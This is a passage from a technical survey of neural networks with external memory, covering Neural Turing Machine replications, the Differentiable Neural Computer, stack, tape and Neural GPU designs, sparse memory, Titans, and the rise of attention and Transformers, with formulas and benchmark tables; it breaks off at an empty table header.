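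This saves many comparisons, but such a rule cannot sort every list correctly. Even if the priorities were spread evenly over all 128 locations, about four lists in five would have at least two of their 20 vectors assigned to the same location. The machine must handle near-ties another way or make mistakes on them. With either controller, it did much better than the LSTM, but the feedforward version needed eight read and write heads for its best result. Graves and colleagues think this may reflect the difficulty of sorting with operations that each handle one vector.

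### Fewer weights for a similar amount of memory

The table gives the number of weights in each network.

| Task | Neural Turing Machine, feedforward controller | Neural Turing Machine, LSTM controller | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17,162 | 67,561 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 16,712 | 66,111 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 146,845 | 70,330 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | 14,656 | 61,749 | 331,905 |
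| Priority sort | 508,305 | 269,038 | 384,424 |

On the copy task, the LSTM had about 79 times as many weights as the Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, and on repeat copy it had more than 300 times as many. Giving an LSTM more memory means adding cells, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of cells. Graves and colleagues went from 256 to 512 cells per layer for repeat copy, which roughly quadrupled the weights.

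Priority sort is an exception. On this task, the machine with a feedforward controller had more weights than the LSTM because it used eight heads and a larger controller. External memory lets a network add storage without adding weights, but a harder procedure may still need a larger controller.

The LSTM was at a disadvantage on copying because it had to learn more than a million weights, while the Neural Turing Machine needed only 17,000. However, the comparison of learning speeds is not entirely even. On copying and repeat copy, Graves and colleagues trained the LSTM with less than a third of the machine's learning rate, so each update changed its weights by less.

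### Replications and unstable training

Graves and colleagues did not release their code, and their description leaves several choices open, including the starting contents of the memory. Collier and Beel (2018) looked at seven open-source versions in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*. The developers of three reported that training sometimes failed because the gradients became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Others reported slow learning or did not report the speed.

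Collier and Beel suspected that the starting contents of the memory affected training. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers, one filled it with a small constant, and one learned the starting contents as weights. They trained the same machine with each method ten times on copying, repeat copy and associative recall, and compared the median errors. The table shows how much longer the random and learned methods took to reach an error near zero than the constant method, which set every number in the memory to 0.000001.

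| Task | Learned starting contents | Random starting contents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times as long | Not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times as long | 5.3 times as long |

The small constant was best on all three tasks. One likely reason is that a network starting with random contents writes on top of noise unless it erases a location first, and the noise is different each time. Collier and Beel also point out that random contents may be unlike any the network was trained on. A constant of exactly zero would not work, because the cosine similarity divides by the length of each row, which would be zero.

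With this setting, the machine trained without the failures that others had reported and learned about as fast as Graves and colleagues had claimed. It learned copying four to five times faster than an LSTM with three layers of 256 cells. Collier and Beel used the same learning rate for every network, so the machine's advantage on copying does not depend on the lower rate that Graves and colleagues gave the LSTM. On repeat copy, the LSTM took only 1.44 times as long as the machine, perhaps because the sequences were shorter. The LSTM did not solve associative recall in the time allowed. The Differentiable Neural Computer, the machine's successor, was at most 1.2 times as fast as the machine on any of the three tasks.

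Collier and Beel tested their networks on sequences of the same lengths as in training, so their results confirm that the machine learns quickly, but not that it can handle longer sequences. Aleš (2018), in *Neural Turing Machines*, a short study with the same main title as the original, tested whether it can handle longer sequences in copying and repeat copy. The machine had a feedforward controller with 100 units and the original 128 × 20 memory, and Aleš trained it on sequences of up to 20 vectors. To keep the test data separate, Aleš trained only on sequences with unequal numbers of ones and zeros and tested only on sequences with equal numbers.

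The results were better than the original ones. Out of 10,000 test sequences at each length, the machine made no mistakes at 10, 20 or 30 vectors. It got 13 sequences wrong at 50 vectors and 36 at 120, which is 99.6 per cent accuracy at six times the training length. Each wrong sequence had one wrong bit out of 400 or 960, and the machine never repeated or skipped a vector. The larger mistake that Graves and colleagues saw at 120 vectors is therefore not an unavoidable result of the design.

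On repeat copy, the machine again had more trouble with extra repetitions than with longer sequences. It trained on up to 10 vectors and 10 repetitions. With 20 vectors and 10 repetitions, 78 of 10,000 test sequences had at least one error. With 10 vectors and 20 repetitions, 4,418 did, and 19 of those had more than 100 wrong bits. With 20 vectors and 20 repetitions, only 104 sequences had errors, although the outputs were twice as long as with 10 vectors and 20 repetitions. Trouble counting past 10 does not explain this difference by itself, because it should make 20 repetitions about as hard with 20 vectors as with 10. Aleš did not explain the difference and left other training runs on this task to later work, so it may be specific to one trained network.

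## Later writable memories: the Differentiable Neural Computer, stacks, tapes and hard pointers

The Neural Turing Machine handles a single list well, but longer tasks require a network to keep several lists apart, reuse space, and return to things it wrote at different times. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, point out three weaknesses. The machine can overwrite memory it still needs, it cannot mark a location as free again, and when its write head jumps to another part of the memory, it can no longer recover the order of the writes before and after the jump. Their Differentiable Neural Computer addresses all three. Other designs from the same years gave networks movable pointers, stacks, tapes whose cells all update at once, or reads that touch only a few locations.

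### Allocating memory and following the order of writing

The Differentiable Neural Computer still reads a weighted average of rows and can still find rows by their contents, but its heads no longer move to neighboring locations. Instead, it keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for every location:

```
kept:   k(i) = (1 − f × r_old(i)), multiplied together over all read heads
usage:  u(i) = (u_old(i) + w_old(i) − u_old(i) × w_old(i)) × k(i)
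```

Here w_old and r_old are the write and read weightings from the previous step, and f is a "free gate" that the controller sets for each read head. Writing to a location pushes its usage towards 1. If a head has just read a location with a weight of 1 and its free gate is 1, the location's usage drops to 0.

The machine then ranks the locations by usage and makes the emptiest ones available to the write head. The emptiest location gets a weight of 1 minus its usage. Each of the others gets 1 minus its own usage, multiplied by the usages of all the locations ranked emptier. With usages of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.01 and 0. If every location is full, all the weights are 0, and the machine must free a location before it can write to a new one. In one test, a network with only 10 locations copied ten sequences with 50 vectors in total, freeing each location immediately after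 reading it.

A table of links records the order of writing:

```
link:  L(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j)) × L_old(i, j) + w(i) × p_old(j)
```

L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to location i directly after location j, and p_old marks the location it wrote to last. If the machine writes to locations 7, 2 and 5 in that order, L(2, 7) and L(5, 2) are close to 1. A read head at location 2 can then step forward to 5 or back to 7, even though the locations are not neighbors. Each read head can step forward, step backward or search by content.

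The table has an entry for every pair of locations, so its size grows with the square of the number of locations. A memory of 512 locations, the largest in the paper, needs about 262,000 entries. Graves and colleagues also tried a version that keeps only a few links per location and found no visible loss of accuracy on copying.

### Finding a route through a graph

To test the Differentiable Neural Computer on structured data, Graves and colleagues described a graph to it as a list of connections in random order. Each connection had a starting point, an end point and a label. They trained it only on random graphs, then tested it on a map of the London Underground and an invented family tree.

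In the traversal task, the network received a starting station and a series of lines to take, and had to name every connection along the way. It answered 98.8 per cent of seven-step questions correctly. Finding a shortest path was harder, and it succeeded on 55.3 per cent of four-step routes. In the family tree task, it had to name a relative from a single relation label, such as "maternal great-uncle". It got 81.8 per cent of four-step relations right, although it had to work out what the labels meant from the answers in training.

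On the Underground map, the network wrote each connection to its own location. One read head then followed the links to retrieve the travel instructions in order, while the other searched by content for the connection that matched the current station and line. The best LSTM in the paper did not pass the first lesson of the traversal curriculum, averaging 37 per cent accuracy after almost two million examples.

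In each curriculum, successive lessons had more points, more connections per point, or longer paths. On traversal, the network moved to the next lesson when it solved 90 per cent of the current one. Graves and colleagues found that it forgot earlier lessons if it trained only on the current one, so on the traversal and family tree tasks they drew 10 per cent of examples from earlier lessons. They credit this strategy to "Learning to Execute", but the combined strategy in that paper, unlike theirs, also included examples harder than the current stage.

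The Differentiable Neural Computer also stored the results of its own calculations. In a puzzle about moving blocks, it read several goals and was told only afterwards which one to carry out. A simple classifier could predict its first move towards a goal from the memory contents just after it wrote that goal, with 89 per cent accuracy, against 17 per cent for guessing from how often each move occurs. A network that runs a program must likewise store intermediate results as well as the numbers it reads.

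### Pointers that learn by trial and error

Both of these machines blend many locations at every step. In 2015, Zaremba and Sutskever had instead tried heads that are each at exactly one place at a time. Their network has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At every step, it moves the input and memory heads one place left or right or leaves them where they are, and it either writes an output symbol or writes nothing. The amount of computation per step does not depend on the length of the tape.

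Backpropagation alone cannot train these all-or-nothing moves, so Zaremba and Sutskever used Reinforce, an algorithm that samples a sequence of moves and makes each one more or less likely according to how well things went afterwards:

```
update for a move = (reward after the move − expected reward) × gradient of log(probability of the move)
```

The reward is higher when the network gives the correct symbols a higher probability. Ordinary backpropagation trains what the network stores in memory and which symbol it writes. Updates from sampled moves are very noisy, so a separate LSTM first reads the whole input and estimates the expected reward for that example. The system was also hard to program correctly. Zaremba and Sutskever found errors in their early versions only after checking the gradients on tiny problems by going through every possible sequence of moves.

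They tested five tasks that rearrange symbols: copying, reversing, copying two or three times, removing repeats from an input that gives every symbol three times, and reversing with an input head that can only move forward. With an ordinary LSTM as the controller, the network learned only plain copying and removing repeats. It learned all five when they added connections that could pass an input symbol directly to the memory or the output. They admit that this change suits rearranging symbols and would not help with many other tasks.

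Only the last of the five tasks requires the memory tape, because in the other four the network can move its input head back and reread a symbol. When the input head could move only forward, so that repeated copying also depended on memory, the network failed at that task. It also failed at long addition in base 3. It performed reasonably on sorting, but with an improvised method that relied heavily on the controller's state.

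The curriculum drew 10 per cent of examples from all difficulty levels, 25 per cent from a range reaching slightly above the current level, and 65 per cent from just above it. Without a curriculum, the network learned none of the harder tasks on sequences longer than about 5. The network either solved a task within 20,000 updates or never did.

### Stacks

A stack allows fewer kinds of access than a tape, which leaves the network less to learn. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave a plain RNN several stacks and let it choose at each step between pushing a new value on top and popping the top value off. As in the Neural Turing Machine, the choice is a blend, so gradient descent can train it:

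```
top:          s(0) = push × new value + pop × s_old(1)
depth i > 0:  s(i) = push × s_old(i − 1) + pop × s_old(i + 1)
```

The push and pop weights add up to 1. Suppose a stack holds 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 from the top down, and the network pushes the value 1 with a weight of 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the pop. The new top is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.93, and the value below it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. A perfect push would give 1 and 0.8. These small errors add up over long sequences, so Joulin and Mikolov sometimes rounded the choice to a full push or pop at test time.

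Joulin and Mikolov trained their stack network on patterns such as a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's, with runs shorter than 20, and tested it on runs of up to 60. With rounding, it handled every length on all five counting patterns. The LSTM did so on three, though they think more careful tuning would have brought it to all five. The stack made a clearer difference when the network had to remember a string of symbols, because the stack network generalized to longer strings and the LSTM did not.

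The strings came back in reverse order, because a stack returns the last item first. The network also learned binary addition with ten stacks. In one trained network, one stack kept track of whether it was reading the first number, reading the second or writing the answer. Other stacks held the two numbers, and another held the carry. Not every training run found such a solution, so training was restarted many times from different random weights.

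### A tape that changes everywhere at once

The Neural GPU, introduced by Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, has no head. It writes the whole input into its state before computing, with 96 numbers for each symbol. A single gated rule then updates all positions at once, and each position's new value depends only on its own previous value and those of its close neighbors. An input of n symbols gets n rounds of updates, so the amount of computation grows with n², which is enough for long multiplication. The design takes its name from graphics processors, which perform many calculations in parallel.

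They trained the network to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The table shows the share of longer test problems in which every output bit was right.

| Problem | Neural GPU | Stack-augmented RNN | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
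| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The Neural GPU had about 30,000 weights and the LSTM about 200,000. The input format helped because the two numbers were padded with zeros to equal length and given with the least significant bit first. The answer therefore began with the lowest bit, where carrying starts, whereas the networks in "Learning to Execute" had to write the most significant digit first.

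The curriculum was a version of the combined strategy. The network moved from 6-bit to 7-bit numbers, for example, when it got more than 90 per cent of outputs entirely right. A fifth of the training batches used a random length between 1 and 20. Kaiser and Sutskever also let the network use six different sets of weights in turn and gradually forced them to become identical. Without this technique, it could barely learn multiplication even on the training examples.

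The results in the table come from the best of 729 training runs. Many networks handled 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000 without an error, and none learned long multiplication in decimal.

Price and colleagues got decimal multiplication to work by training larger networks in base 2, then base 4, and finally base 10. A medium-sized network failed when they trained it only in base 10. They also trained a network on binary expressions with several numbers and a mixture of the four arithmetic operations. After training on expressions of 41 symbols, it correctly evaluated 30 per cent of those with 201 symbols. This is the Neural GPU task most like running a program, since the network has to work out the order of operations from the text.

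Besides long carries, they found failures on inputs that looked easy. A network that multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with less than 1 per cent error computed 2 × 2 correctly, but got it wrong when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded in this way. Different networks failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks removes these errors, but all the networks failed on long carries.

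The random starting weights made a large difference here as well. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network 1,121 times. In 94 per cent of the runs, the network got at least half of the sums wrong once a carry ran through 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5 per cent lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best network lasted to 112.

*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reduced this dependence on luck. The revised network learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and every trained network had less than 1 per cent error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. It also learned decimal multiplication, with each digit encoded in binary.

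### Reading only a few locations

Blended reads need the most storage during training, because a straightforward implementation keeps a copy of the network's entire memory for every step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, calculate that a Neural Turing Machine with 64,000 locations needs 29 gibibytes to train on a sequence of 100 steps.

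Their Sparse Access Memory reads only the four or eight rows that best match the key. It finds them with a search index instead of comparing the key with every row. It writes either to rows it has just read or to the least recently used row. Because few rows change at each step, training can store only the changes and undo them one by one during the backward pass. This cut the 29 gibibytes to 7.8 mebibytes. With a million locations, one forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds instead of 12 seconds.

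Although it ignored most of its memory, the sparse network learned copying about as quickly as the Neural Turing Machine and did better on associative recall and sorting. Rae and colleagues then trained it on associative recall with a curriculum that doubled the maximum sequence length whenever the error fell far enough. Each batch used a random length up to that maximum. After training on sequences of up to 10,000 steps, the network still worked on sequences of 200,000 steps.

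They applied the same idea to the Differentiable Neural Computer, and with 2,000 memory locations the sparse version ran more than 400 times faster than the original. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short invented stories, the sparse version failed one kind, compared with two for the original.

### Comparing states, stacks and tapes

These papers used different tasks and training methods, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of memory a task needs. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models to compare five kinds of networks on 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognize them. Regular languages, at the bottom, need only a machine with a fixed number of states. Context-free languages need a stack as well, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose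 entries are all accessible.

They gave a plain RNN either a stack or a tape and also tested an LSTM and a Transformer. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives character accuracy for seven of the tasks. Guessing scores 50 per cent, except on bracketed arithmetic and sorting, where it scores 20 per cent.

| Task | Memory needed | Plain RNN | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
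|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | State | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Stack | 41 | 96 | 95 | 59 | 33 |
| Write a string twice | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

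The first five rows follow the theory closely, apart from the Transformer. A stack is enough to reverse a string but not to repeat it in the original order, because reading the stack removes its contents. A tape still holds the string after the first reading.

Bracketed arithmetic is the task most like the nested programs in "Learning to Execute". The stack network pushed its current result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed, as a programmer would. However, the task uses only remainders after division by 5, so the numbers stay small and the network needs no long carries.

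Three results were exceptions. The LSTM sorted almost perfectly because the task has only a few different symbols, so counting how often each one occurs is enough. No network learned multiplication, which needs more computation than one pass over the input allows. Transformers failed even on parity, a regular task. Delétang and colleagues suggest this happened because the signals marking each symbol's position take on unfamiliar values in longer sequences.

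Each score is the best of ten random starts, and a failure may only mean that this training method did not find the right weights. The LSTM variant of Irie and colleagues copied 500 binary digits, so the LSTM's failure to reverse long strings does not show that its state was too small.

### Why large language models did not adopt them

None of these designs became a standard part of large language models. No experiment isolates the reason, but the papers suggest several obstacles. The most obvious was the amount of computation each step required, and sparse reads largely removed that obstacle.

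Sequential training was harder to avoid. A network that writes to its memory at every step has to finish one step before it can compute what the next one reads. Kaiser and Sutskever criticized the Neural Turing Machine for this, and sparse access does not remove the limitation. A Transformer never overwrites the vectors it has stored, so in training it can process all positions of a text at once. The Neural GPU is also parallel, but it needs as many rounds as the input has symbols, and each round passes information only between nearby positions, which is slow when related words are far apart.

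Training was also unstable. The stack network needed random restarts, the best Neural GPU came from hundreds of training runs, and the network with movable pointers failed completely unless it learned quickly. Repeating training hundreds of times is practical for a network with 30,000 weights but not for one with billions.

The benefit on ordinary text was also small. Joulin and Mikolov measured how well their stack network predicted words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. The stack network scored 118, better than the plain RNN's 129 but slightly worse than the LSTM's 115, even though its memory had made a large difference on artificial patterns.

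### Memories written during use

Interest in writable memory returned in a different form, in which a network changes some of its own weights while it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a long-term memory that is itself a small neural network. To store a value under a key, the system takes a step of gradient descent that makes the small network better at producing the value when it receives the key:

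```
S_t = η × S_(t-1) − θ × (gradient of the memory's error on the new item)
M_t = (1 − α) × M_(t-1) + S_t
```

M holds the memory's weights. The system computes three settings from the input: η controls how much of the previous change carries over, θ how strongly the new item counts, and α how much the memory forgets. Suppose the memory is a single weight of 0.7, the key is 1, the new value is 0.2, and the error is half the squared difference. The gradient is then 0.5. With η and α at 0, the weight becomes 0.2 if θ = 1 and 0.45 if θ = 0.5. In this simple case, the update works like that of the linear RNN DeltaNet.

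Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when an item differs from what the memory would predict. Each update carries over part of the previous one, because the gradient can become tiny soon after a surprising event and the memory would then miss what follows. The system splits the input into chunks and computes the updates in parallel, which avoids much of the slow step-by-step training of earlier writable memories. The memory can provide extra context for attention, gate attention's output, or act as a separate layer. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the design to offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded behavior.

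According to Behrouz and colleagues, Titans beat recent recurrent models on a range of tasks and matched or approached Transformers that could attend to the entire input. It also worked on inputs of more than two million tokens in tests of recalling one fact hidden in a long text. Recalling one fact requires far less storage than copying two million random tokens, especially if the fact stands out from the surrounding text.

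Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system on a small scale because the original code was not available. In a film recommendation test, scored by how high the right film ranked, adding the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, while a standard Transformer that did not split its input scored 0.45. In a test of filling in missing words, the system got 5.5 per cent right with the memory and 5.2 per cent without it, while an ordinary Transformer got 5.6 per cent. The memory thus recovered much of what the system lost by splitting its input into chunks, but all three word models were too weak for us to learn much about large ones from them.

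They also tested whether the memory could learn by itself, by freezing the rest of the network and updating only the memory on new text. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly fell. One explanation they offer is that the frozen part kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately. It gave a small version of Titans 10, 25 or 50 facts. The training error showed that Titans had stored them all, but it completed only 0 to 40 per cent of the facts correctly when it had to produce the answer itself, and chose the right answer from a list 45 to 85 per cent of the time. The paper's own system, which looks up facts by exact key in an ordinary table, got every answer right. The paper promotes that system and tested Titans only with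 vectors of 128 numbers, so a larger or better-tuned version might do better. Even so, 50 facts is a very small load, and a program needs exact lookup to read back a variable.

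## Attention over everything already read

A network with a writable memory has to learn where to store each item, which caused much of the trouble in training the designs of 2014 to 2016. Attention removes this problem by keeping one vector for each symbol the network reads. The network learns only how to look things up, by taking a weighted average of the stored vectors.

### Alignment in translation

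Attention began as a change to translation systems like Sutskever and colleagues', which pass the whole source sentence through a single vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences. Their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, came out a month before "Learning to Execute".

Their system reads the source sentence with two RNNs of 1,000 units each, one running forwards and the other backwards. At each word it joins the two states into a vector of 2,000 numbers, which describes the word and its surroundings. It keeps all of these vectors, so ten words take 20,000 numbers and fifty words take 100,000. Before writing each word of the translation, it computes a new average:

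```
score:    e_j = a(s, h_j)
weight:   α_j = exp(e_j) / sum over k of exp(e_k)
context:  c   = sum over j of α_j × h_j
```

Here h_j is the stored vector for source word j, s is the current state of the writing network, and a is a small neural network trained together with the rest of the system. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much the system draws on each source word. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the system gave most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European".

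Bahdanau and colleagues trained each system twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The table shows the BLEU scores for English-to-French translation.

| Longest training sentence | Single vector of fixed size | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |

The fixed-vector system got much worse as sentences grew longer, but the attention system with the 50-word limit did not, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence about hospital admissions, the fixed-vector system translated the first part correctly but then made mistakes, turning a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into his state of health.

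A system with a fixed vector can still translate well. A single LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 on the same language pair, above the 28.5 that the attention system reached after longer training. The two systems differ in size and training, so only the comparison within the table isolates the effect of attention.

### Memory networks and repeated lookups

The memory network of Weston and colleagues picked the best-scoring sentences outright instead of averaging over all of them. Backpropagation cannot easily train such a choice, so the training data had to mark which sentences supported each answer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a weighted average, and the network could then learn from questions and answers alone:

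```
weight:      p_i = softmax(u · m_i)
read:        o   = sum over i of p_i × c_i
next query:  u'  = u + o
```

As in the translation system, softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The query u starts as a vector for the question. Each sentence has two vectors, m_i for matching against the query and c_i for computing the result of the lookup. The network can repeat the lookup, and each repetition, or hop, uses a query that includes the previous result.

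In one test story, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple. The question is where the apple is. The sentence about dropping the apple does not name a room, so the network needs a second lookup to find where Sam was. The table shows the error rates on questions that depend on one, two or three sentences of the story.

| Sentences needed | LSTM | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
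|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two | 80% | 62.0% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Three | 80% | 76.9% | 31.6% | 33.1% |

All three memory networks stored the same sentences but differed in how many reads could build on earlier ones. The original memory network, trained with the supporting sentences marked, made no errors on any of the three kinds. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) later added a small buffer and a separate reasoning module to this kind of store.

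### Queries, keys and values

The translation system still used RNNs to produce the vectors it stored. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the RNNs and called the result the Transformer. In each layer, learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query q, a key k and a value v. The formula for one query appears below, next to the Neural Turing Machine's content match.

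```
Transformer:             w(i) = softmax(q · k_i / √d)      read = sum of w(i) × v_i
Neural Turing Machine:   w(i) = softmax(β × K(k, M(i)))    read = sum of w(i) × M(i)
```

The Neural Turing Machine and the Transformer both compare a vector with every stored entry, turn the scores into weights and return a weighted average. They control the sharpness of the weights differently. The Neural Turing Machine uses cosine similarity K, which never exceeds 1, so it multiplies K by a factor β to concentrate the weights. The Transformer uses a plain dot product, whose typical size grows with d, the length of the key. For vectors with 64 independent random components of mean 0 and variance 1, that size is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish, so they divided the scores by √d, which brings the typical size back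 to 1.

The Transformer also matches a query against one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. In the Neural Turing Machine, each row of memory serves as its own key, so a head has to find a number by something written in the same row. In a Transformer, the entry for `j=8584` could have a key that represents the name j and a value that represents the number. A later query for j would then retrieve the number, whatever it is.

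Each layer runs eight such lookups in parallel, then applies a small feedforward network to each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and the feedforward network processes the information gathered at each one. The standard model has six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output. Each output position can also attend to the output symbols before it.

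Attention by itself ignores order. If the stored vectors swapped places, the average would be the same. Vaswani and colleagues therefore marked each input vector's position by adding a signal built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They chose waves because a fixed step along the sequence then corresponds to a fixed linear transformation of the signal, which they expected would help the model learn to attend a given number of places back. The signal partly serves the same purpose as the shift in the Neural Turing Machine, but the Transformer has to learn how to move its attention.

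An error signal passes directly from an output to any stored vector, so training can connect an answer to the digits it depends on even when they are more than 50 steps apart, the limit Zaremba and Sutskever faced. Training can also process all positions at once, but the layer must compare every position with every other. An attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations for n symbols with vectors of length d, while a recurrent layer needs n × d². With d = 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for 50 symbols, and about ten times as many for 5,000.

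### Entries that stay

The Neural Turing Machine can erase a row and write something else there. Attention has no such operation, and a program that assigns a variable twice shows the consequence:

```
a=3
b=5
a=7
print(a)
```

An attention store keeps both assignments to a, whereas a memory with erasure could hold one row for a and replace the 3 with 7. Suppose each stored value is the number itself, and a query for a scores 5 against both of its entries and 0 against the entry for b. The two entries for a then get a weight of 0.498 each, and the read returns 5.0, a value never assigned to a. If the position signal adds 4 to the score of the later entry, that entry gets 98 per cent of the weight and the read returns 6.93.

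So the network has to work out at every read which entry is current. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had the same problem with their stories, where Sam's visit to the kitchen stays in memory after he has left. They added a learned vector for the age of each sentence so that the network could tell older entries from newer ones.

A Transformer computes a new vector for each position in every layer, so the number of layers limits how many times it can update a position. When it writes its output one symbol at a time, the keys and values of earlier output symbols stay fixed. It therefore avoids one of the Neural Turing Machine's weaknesses, which was that it could overwrite something it still needed.

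### Documented links and resemblances

Graves and colleagues list the attention in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system among the precursors of their Neural Turing Machine. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe their network as an extension of the same translation system and call the Neural Turing Machine closely related. They consider their model simpler, partly because it always writes memories in sequence and so needs no sharpening.

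Vaswani and colleagues cite the translation system, the end-to-end memory network and the Neural GPU. They say a later version of the Neural GPU shared their aim of reducing sequential computation, and Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote both the Neural GPU and Transformer papers. Vaswani and colleagues call the keys and values that come from the input "memory keys and values". They cite neither the Neural Turing Machine nor "Learning to Execute", so the similarity between the two formulas above does not show that one came from the other, and both designs could draw on the translation work.

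"Learning to Execute" and the paper that introduced attention do not cite each other. The two lines of work were first combined in 2018, when two groups tested networks with attention on programs from "Learning to Execute". Oriol Vinyals, whom Zaremba and Sutskever thank for useful discussions, co-wrote both 2018 papers.

### Attention inside a fixed-size memory

Santoro and colleagues were interested in long or endless streams of input, for which a store that grows with every symbol becomes impractical. Their Relational Memory Core keeps a small, fixed number of rows, called slots, and uses attention to let them exchange information. At each step the network treats the new input x as an extra row:

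```
proposal:  M' = softmax( (M W_q) ([M; x] W_k)^T / √d ) [M; x] W_v
update:    new slot = forget gate × old slot + input gate × g(proposed slot)
```

M is the matrix of slots, [M; x] is M with x added as a last row, and g is a small network. The keys and values come from all the rows of [M; x], but the queries come only from M, so the result has as many rows as M and the memory never grows. Each slot is updated as in an LSTM cell, except that its candidate value also depends on the contents of every other slot.

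Santoro and colleagues suspected that ordinary memories could store items well but had trouble relating them to one another. To test this, they had networks read eight random vectors and identify which one was, for example, third farthest from vector 5. An LSTM and a Differentiable Neural Computer scored below 30 per cent, while the Relational Memory Core reached 91 per cent.

They then ran the program tasks at length 5 and nesting 2, without teacher forcing at test time. The core had two or four slots with 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in total. The table gives character accuracy as a percentage. The entity network is a bank of LSTMs whose states the model sums to produce an output.

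| Model | Copy | Write twice | Addition | Conditions | Full programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 66.1 |
| Entity network | 91.8 | 62.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 73.4 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 83.8 | 69.5 |
| Relational Memory Core | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 79.0 |

How well a network copied did not predict how well it ran programs. The entity network was the worst at copying and the second best on full programs. The Differentiable Neural Computer copied perfectly and had a separate memory of 80 rows, but it did much worse than the LSTM on programs with conditions.

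The scores are the best from a range of settings for each model, so small differences mean little. They also measure accuracy per character. If errors were independent, a model with 79 per cent accuracy would get only about 31 per cent of five-digit answers entirely right. Santoro and colleagues did not claim to know why their design worked better, though they noted that the best LSTMs had many more weights than the best Relational Memory Cores.

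### One layer applied many times

The Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues has the same growing store as an ordinary Transformer, but it applies a single layer repeatedly instead of passing its vectors through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. In each round, every position gathers information from the others by attention, and a shared function then updates its vector. A signal added to the vectors marks both the round and the position.

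Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, explain why sharing weights across layers should help with a sequence of operations. An ordinary Transformer learns successive operations in successive layers, so an operation that a program needs twice has to be learned twice. If addition always comes first in training, the later layers may never learn to add. With shared weights, every layer can use any operation the network has learned. The drawback is that a single layer's weights have to hold everything.

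The number of rounds can also vary. In one version, each position computes a probability of stopping in every round, and its vector stays fixed once the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. On questions about short stories, positions averaged 2.3 rounds when the answer depended on one sentence of the story, 3.1 when it depended on two, and 3.8 when it depended on three.

Dehghani and colleagues tested programs of the same length and nesting and also reported sequence accuracy, which the table gives in per cent.

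| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
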